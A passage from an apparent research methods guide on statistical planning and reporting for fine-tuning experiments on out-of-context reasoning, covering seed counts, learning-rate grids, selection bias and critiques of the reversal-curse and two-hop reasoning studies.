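The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats σ as known. A real test has to estimate σ, so it needs at least one or two more runs per setting. Even so, a handful of runs is enough to detect the large effects that researchers have reported, such as a preference rising from 0% to 78% with a weight penalty. Showing that one LoRA rank beats another by 5 points may take more runs than is practical.

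With one run per setting, the scores of two settings must differ by more than 1.96√2 σ, or about 2.77 standard deviations, to exceed the difference that seeds alone would usually produce. If σ is 15 points, that is about 42 points.

Three runs per setting can also be too few for some tests to reach significance. The exact Mann–Whitney test, for example, uses only the order of the scores. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run at one setting beats every run at the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports this p-value on every measure and notes that it is not a null result. With four runs per setting, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

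A small p-value from a few runs can be misleading too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs that differed only in random seed into two groups of five and found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). The test used measurements from the whole course of training, and it may have exaggerated the significance because neighbouring measurements resemble each other. Testing only one final score per run avoids that problem.

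Bouthillier and colleagues suggest comparing two methods by how often a run of one would beat a run of the other. They count a method as meaningfully better if it wins at least 75% of the time. Detecting a 75% win rate with a 5% risk of missing it takes 29 runs of each method. Detecting a 55% win rate would take more than 700.

They also recommend pairing the runs, which means using the same seed, data and code names for both methods and analysing the differences within pairs. If paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of pairs needed. Questions can be paired too. If both methods answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

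For OOCR, using the same code names and distances across the compared runs is likely to help more than using the same seed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixing the data order reduced the standard deviation of the loss by only about 7%. A LoRA run and a full fine-tuning run also can't share the adapter's starting values, because full fine-tuning has no adapter.

### How far apart to set the learning rates

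A logarithmic grid with a factor of g between neighbouring rates is certain to include a rate inside the usable band only if the top of the band is at least g times the bottom. Covering a range from L to H takes

1 + ln(H/L)/ln g

rates, rounded up. If the band is narrower than g, covers a factor of w, and could lie anywhere in the range, the chance that the grid includes a rate inside it is ln w/ln g. The table shows the results for a range from 0.000001 to 0.001.

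| Factor between rates | Number of rates | Chance of hitting a band 3 times wide | Chance of hitting a band 1.8 times wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 48% | 26% |
| 3.16 (half a decade) | 7 | 95% | 51% |
| 2 | 11 | 100% | 85% |
| 1.78 (a quarter of a decade) | 13 | 100% | 100% |

Both widths are realistic for a training task, judging by Lee and colleagues' Gemma mathematics runs at batch sizes 64 and 16. The band could be narrower for OOCR.

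Half-decade steps are reasonable for a first pass because scores usually change gradually on the lower side of the band, so a rate just below it should still show some effect. The experimenter can then add rates halfway between the best rate and its neighbours on a logarithmic scale. If 0.0001 looks best, the new rates are about 0.000056 and 0.00018.

When only the learning rate varies, an even grid needs fewer values than random choices do. By the same (1 − p)ⁿ rule, it takes 17 random rates to have a 95% chance of hitting a band half a decade wide, which is a sixth of this range. A grid with half-decade spacing is certain to hit the band with seven. Random choices become more attractive when several hyperparameters vary together, because the grid grows quickly. Seven learning rates, three batch sizes, three training lengths and four ranks make 252 settings.

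A grid that includes a usable learning rate can still miss the effect if only some seeds succeed at that rate. If one rate is usable and 30% of its runs succeed, three seeds will all fail 34% of the time. With two such rates and three seeds each, all six runs would fail 12% of the time.

### Why the best setting looks too good

The highest measured score among several settings is usually above that setting's true score, as it is among several checkpoints. Suppose ten settings have the same true score, and their measured scores are independent and normally distributed around it. The probability that all ten fall below a given level is F¹⁰, where F is the probability that one does. F¹⁰ is one half when F is 0.933, so the median of the highest score is 1.50 standard deviations above the true score. Its mean is 1.54 standard deviations above.

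| Equally good settings | Average excess of the best one, in standard deviations | Excess with three runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 points |
| 7 | 1.35 | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 13 points |
| 21 | 1.89 | 16 points |

The last column uses the standard error of a three-run mean, 15/√3 or 8.7 points. With only one run per setting, the best of ten settings would be 23 points too high. Testing every setting for significance doesn't solve the problem. With 21 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%.

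The remedy is to run the winning setting again with fresh seeds and leave the runs that selected it out of the final average. Picking the best seed causes the same problem as picking the best setting. Le and Cao argue that keeping the luckiest seed amounts to tuning the seed. Dodge and colleagues mention a follow-up to BERT, an early language model, that openly reported the best of 20 or 100 random starts. Readers could take this into account, but the best of 100 runs that differ only by chance is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true mean.

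Picking the best result also distorts comparisons between methods when one gets a larger search. Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers and found that the simpler one did better when each got fewer than ten random settings, but the more complex one did better with larger searches. They recommend plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried.

Their method of estimating that curve makes the expected best score too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, because it treats the observed scores as if they could be drawn more than once. In an invented example, the observed scores are 10%, 20% and 60%, and a search tries two settings. The three possible pairs have best scores of 20%, 60% and 60%, an average of 47%. If the same score can be drawn twice, the average drops to 41%.

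Tang and colleagues recommend averaging over distinct sets, as in the first calculation. They also found that 95% bootstrap intervals, which are commonly used for these curves, contained the true value only about 70% of the time for searches of 20 settings. Averaging and the bootstrap both assume randomly chosen settings, so they don't apply directly to a fixed grid. With a grid, giving every method the same number of learning rates and seeds is simpler.

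### A two-stage plan

The plan below uses the City 50337 task to compare full fine-tuning, LoRA on all layers and LoRA on one layer. Batch size, data and training length stay fixed.

1. **Sweep.** Use seven learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 for each method, with three seeds at each rate. This takes 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 runs. The range is wide enough to allow for LoRA's higher best rates.
2. **Choose.** Discard settings that fail the coherence check, then pick the one with the highest average OOCR score. Write this rule down before looking at the scores.
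3. **Confirm.** Train ten new runs at the chosen setting and ten control runs, all with fresh seeds. The controls use the same setting and code names, but the distances point to other cities. This shows how often training of this kind makes the model say "Paris" without evidence for Paris.
4. **Report.** Give the result of the 20 new runs as the main finding and the 63 earlier runs as the search that led to it.

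The total is 83 runs. With a spread of 15 points in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference between the chosen setting and its control extends about 14 points either side of the estimate. The experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 20 points. If each run is scored as a success or a failure and no control run succeeds, five successes out of ten are significant on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for counts (p = 0.03), but four are not (p = 0.09).

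To compare two methods instead, the experimenter would do ten new runs of each method at its own best setting from the sweep. The second method then replaces the control, but a claim that either method produces OOCR still needs a baseline.

If no setting beats its baseline in the sweep, the ten confirmation runs should use the learning rate at which the model learns the training task best while staying coherent. If all ten fail, the upper limit on the success rate at that setting is 26%. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 29 runs, all of them failures.

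This plan tunes once and then repeats only the chosen setting. Repeating the whole search ten times would show how much the choice of setting depends on chance, but it would take 630 runs. Bouthillier and colleagues compared these approaches and found that 100 repeats took 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours with a single search. A single search supports a claim about the chosen setting, but it gives weaker evidence of how well the method would do if someone else tuned it from the beginning.

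Dodge and colleagues also recommend reporting the range searched, the number of settings tried and the rule for choosing between them. Of the 50 language-processing papers they sampled from a 2018 conference, 8% reported the range and 10% reported the number. Lee and colleagues found that many of the LoRA papers that tuned their settings reported only the best result. Readers then can't tell whether the search covered the best setting for each method.

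### What the plan costs, and a cheaper version

The replication of subliminal learning took about 518 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, for roughly 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed. That is about half an hour each, including data generation and testing. At this rate, 83 runs would take about 40 hours on one card. Full fine-tuning needs much more memory than LoRA, and a latent-variable run may take longer, so the computing needed could be several times greater.

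An experimenter with about half the budget could spend it like this:

| Stage | Full plan | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 7 rates × 3 methods × 3 seeds = 63 | 7 rates × 3 methods × 1 seed = 21 |
| Second look | none | 2 more seeds at the 2 best rates of each method = 12 |
| Confirmation | 10 chosen + 10 control = 20 | 5 chosen + 5 control = 10 |
| Total | 83 | 43 |

The second look matters because one run per learning rate doesn't reliably show which rate is best. If seven rates were equally good, the highest of their single-run scores would be about 20 points too high on average.

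The plan with fewer runs is weaker mainly for small effects and negative results. With five runs in each group, the half-width of the interval for the difference grows from 14 to 22 points, and five failures out of five are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. A setting that works for 30% of seeds has a 70% chance of failing in the first pass, and it may not be tested again.

Showing only that OOCR is possible takes fewer runs. Testing one method at seven learning rates, followed by five new runs and five controls, takes 17 runs. If all five new runs produce the answer "Paris" and none of the controls do, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.008.

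## Judging a reported positive or negative result

Seventeen runs may be enough to show that OOCR is possible, but other claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The effect can occur | A model trained on the distances can name City 50337 as Paris | One setting that works again with fresh seeds and beats a control |
| The effect is typical | Models trained on the distances usually name Paris | Success across a stated range of settings |
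| The effect does not occur | Models trained on the distances do not name Paris | A search that would have found the effect if it existed |

Readers can easily mistake evidence that an effect can occur for evidence that it is typical. The wolf students whose preference vanished under a different system prompt show only that strong transfer can occur. A claim that an effect is typical also has to name the range of settings it covers, because anyone could lower the share of successes by adding learning rates that are far too low.

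How much a negative result should change a reader's mind depends on d, the probability that the search would have found the effect if it existed. If the search rarely produces false positives, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the search = odds before × (1 − d),

where the odds are those that the effect exists. Suppose a reader starts at 50% (**an invented figure**). A half-decade grid has a 95% chance of including a rate in a band three times wide. If 30% of runs succeed at that rate, at least one of three seeds succeeds 66% of the time. This makes d about 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.63, so a negative result lowers the reader's probability from 50% to 27%.

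If the search used only LoRA, and the reader thinks there is an even chance that the effect needs full fine-tuning, d halves to 0.31 and the probability falls only to 41%. Extra seeds would barely help, because d could not exceed 0.48 even with unlimited seeds.

### What a negative result needs

A negative result covers only the models, methods, learning rates, data sizes and seeds that the researchers tried. Within that scope, it is convincing if the experiment meets these requirements:

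1. The model learned the training task, as measured on held-out examples.
2. The sweep bounded the learning rate on both sides. At the lowest rates the model did not learn the task, and at the highest it failed the control questions.
3. The researchers tried more than one fine-tuning method, or at least more than one LoRA rank. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open model and found transfer for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The later study found a strong preference for eagles at rank 64.
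4. There was enough distinct data. Full fine-tuning seemed unable to transmit a cat preference until researchers used 500,000 sequences.
5. There were enough seeds, and they varied the right thing. In the same LoRA study, the seed used to generate the data mattered much more than the training seed. Ten students trained on one unlucky dataset could therefore all fail.
6. The same pipeline recovered a known effect. If the code cannot reproduce a published OOCR result on the same model, a failure on a new task may come from a bug in the training or grading.

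A known effect used to test a pipeline should be about as hard to detect as the new one. A pipeline that detects a cat preference of 78% might still miss an effect of 2%. Drake and Eberstadt's near-zero result for full fine-tuning on insecure code is more convincing because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce emergent misalignment in their experiments.

### The search behind the reversal curse

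*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reports one of the best-known negative results about learning from training documents. Models were fine-tuned on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They could often answer questions that followed the order of the training sentence, but almost never questions that reversed it, such as who directed "A Journey Through Time". This is a failure of OOCR in the broad sense, since there is no latent variable to infer.

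The researchers write that a rigorous negative is difficult because some untried setting might always work. Their search covered the following:

| Model and data | Method | Learning rates | Batch sizes | Epochs | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-350M | OpenAI's service | multipliers of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 10 | sweep of 20 settings |
| GPT-3 at four sizes, up to 175B | OpenAI's service | multiplier of 0.2 | 16 | not given | 3 seeds per size |
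| GPT-3-350M, 40,000 documents | OpenAI's service | multiplier of 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 1 run |
| Llama-7B | full fine-tuning | 0.000001, 0.000002, 0.00001, 0.00002 | 1, 4, 16 | not given | sweep of 12 settings |
| Llama-7B, one fact | prompt tuning | 0.003 | 32 | 50 | 10 seeds |
| Llama-7B, 13B and 30B, question-and-answer instructions | full fine-tuning | the same four rates | 8, 32, 128 | 5, then 20 at the best setting | 5 seeds per size at the best setting |

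Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a few extra input vectors instead.

The models had clearly learned the facts. When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3-175B gave the right name from a reworded description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. When the statements were in the prompt, GPT-3 models could reverse nearly all of them, so the form of the question did not cause the failures.

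Berglund and colleagues also looked for learning too weak to change the model's answers. In 12 GPT-3 runs, they compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data, and found no sign of such learning. No run showed a significant difference, and in 11 of the 12 the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one.

These experiments are good evidence that GPT-3 and Llama-1 models do not learn to reverse facts they have seen in only one order when trained by ordinary next-word prediction. They covered two model families, three ways of training and an elevenfold range of dataset sizes. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to teach the models that such statements can be reversed.

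The hyperparameter search has some gaps. The best batch size for GPT-3 was the largest one tried, the larger GPT-3 models were run with only one setting, and nobody repeated the run on 40,000 documents. None of the Llama experiments used LoRA. On their own, three failures at 175B are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%, but the log-probabilities make it less likely that a few more seeds would have succeeded.

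Other training methods did overcome the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports accuracy of about 80% on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, compared with 0% for Llama. Changing the fine-tuning objective raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and with its word order reversed, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks.

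Reversing the text shows the model the description before the name, so it no longer has to generalise from one order to the other. Both studies are consistent with the finding about ordinary training, but they show that the reversal curse does not limit all language models.

### The search behind the two-hop result

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, tested whether a model can combine two facts from separate documents without writing out the intermediate step. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born.

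The experiment used 693 pairs of facts, with 30 phrasings of each training question. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that required both facts, along with its answer, to teach the model to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00001 | 16 | 1 | about 4,290 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00002 | 16 | 1 | about 4,290 |
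| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | multiplier of 6 | 45 | 1 | about 1,520 |

All four models scored at chance when they had to answer directly. The two open models also assigned the correct city no more probability than a random one. The Llama results are averages over three seeds. The paper reports one setting per model and no sweep of the learning rate or the number of epochs.

The paper's controls are better than its hyperparameter sweep. The fine-tuned models answered many of the test questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, so they had learned the facts. When both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama could answer some questions directly. This shows that the pipeline could detect success, but another learning rate might still have worked for facts in separate documents.

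The small models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch also failed to combine facts that had never been part of a combination in training, even after 2 million steps. Training for a single epoch was therefore probably not the only reason for the failure.

Balesni and colleagues went further and suggested that language models lack a general ability to reason in this way. The 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, withdrew that broad conclusion. For the revision, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on new facts linking fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked about the real thing, for example who created the language.

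Averaged over 17 datasets, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any steps. It knew only about 65% of the real-world facts involved, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions it could be expected to answer. It still failed when both facts were invented.

The successful runs used a learning rate of 0.00000075, a batch size of 4 and 20 epochs, quite different from the settings in the table. According to a footnote, preliminary experiments ruled out the learning rate, the number of epochs and paraphrasing as explanations for the gap. The researchers must therefore have tried more settings than they reported, but readers can't tell how thorough the search was without the ranges and scores.

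The published search supports a claim only about pairs of newly learned facts in four models, most of them tested at one setting. A wider learning-rate sweep would not have justified the broader claim, because the later success depended on a different kind of fact. Results on facts from pretraining can also change quickly as models improve. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions about real facts, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60%.

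### What a positive result needs

A positive result can be convincing without a wide sweep or even a high average score. If six of ten runs succeed at one learning rate and no control run does, the effect is real at that rate. The main danger is that the researchers selected a lucky or misleading result from many attempts.

Researchers should choose the settings without using the final test questions, then report runs with new seeds. If every question is about Paris, holding out some phrasings for the final test is not enough. A learning rate that happens to work for Paris will work for all the phrasings, so the final test needs questions about other cities.

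The control needs as much tuning as the main condition. If researchers try 21 settings on the real distances and one on the control distances, only the real distances have 21 chances of a lucky score. Rerunning both conditions with fresh seeds, as in the two-stage plan, removes this advantage.

The outputs must also be coherent. In the two-hop experiments, the researchers restricted the open models to valid answers when testing them without written steps. This keeps formatting errors from lowering a model's score, but it can also hide damage to the model, so experimenters who do this should check some free-form answers too.

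Finally, the paper should show every run, including failures and runs that the coherence check excluded.

### A reporting table

The table below lists what a paper should contain. The last two columns apply this list to the two-hop success with one real and one invented fact, and to the main reversal experiments on fictional people.

| What to report | Positive: two-hop with a real fact | Negative: reversal curse |
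|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | The model can combine a new fact with one from pretraining | Models trained on one order do not answer in the other |
| Models | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3 at four sizes, Llama-7B |
| Fine-tuning methods | Not named | OpenAI's service, full fine-tuning, prompt tuning |
| All learning rates tried | Only the chosen rate, "carefully tuned" | Yes |
| Batch size and training length | 4; 20 epochs | 1 to 16; 10 epochs in the GPT-3 sweep |
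| Amount of data | 17 datasets of about 20 facts | 3,600 and 40,000 documents |
| Rule for choosing the setting | Not given | "Best performing", without naming the score |
| Number of seeds | 3 per dataset | 3 per GPT-3 size at the chosen setting |
| Training-task score | Over 99% on the new facts | 50.0% and 96.7% at 175B |
| Baseline or control | Loss on shuffled answers | Probability of a random name |
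| Coherence check | None reported; only valid answers allowed | None reported, but correct answers in the trained order |
| Results of every run | Averages, with a breakdown by type of question | Log-probabilities for all 12 GPT-3 runs |
| Known effect recovered | Not needed for a positive | Recall in the trained order; reversal within the prompt |

The positive result is convincing despite the missing entries, because a lucky choice of learning rate is unlikely to produce an average of 20% across 17 datasets with three seeds each. But the paper does not show how narrow the range of working learning rates is, so it can't establish that the ability is typical of models fine-tuned on such facts.

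For the negative result, it would help most to know which score the researchers used to choose the setting. They probably used accuracy in the trained order, since reverse accuracy was close to zero throughout the sweep. That setting may not be the one most likely to produce reversal, but this matters less because reverse accuracy was also near zero at every other setting.

### When a full sweep costs too much

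Researchers may object that they can't afford dozens of runs on a very large model or a paid fine-tuning service. In the reversal-curse experiments, costs rose quickly with model size. The GPT-3-350M sweep was part of an experiment that cost about $100 in API fees. For Llama-30B, an epoch typically took 20 to 160 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, so sweeping 12 settings for five epochs each would take 20 to 160 hours.

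A small budget is a good reason to make a narrower claim, such as "GPT-4o did not combine these facts after one epoch at a learning rate multiplier of 6," which other researchers can build on. Claiming that language models cannot combine separately learned facts requires a much larger search, whatever the budget.

It also helps to sweep settings on a smaller model from the same family and start the large model at the best one, as Berglund and colleagues did with GPT-3. But that setting may not transfer, because the best learning rate can change with model size. In two of their three runs at 175B, the correct and random names both had average log-probabilities of about −10 to −11, while in the third both were about −19. The setting may have been less stable at that size, but three runs are too few to tell.

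The small model may also lack the ability. Training on insecure code, for instance, made Drake and Eberstadt's largest Qwen model misaligned but had little effect on the smaller ones. Tests on the small model can then identify which learning rates teach the training task, but not which ones produce the effect.

To partly check whether the small model's best learning rate transfers to the large model, the experimenter could fine-tune the large model at that rate, a third of it and three times it, with three seeds each. If the large model learns the training task and stays coherent at the middle rate but shows no OOCR in any of the nine runs, the paper can report a negative result for that model over a ninefold range of learning rates. It should list the small-model sweep separately.
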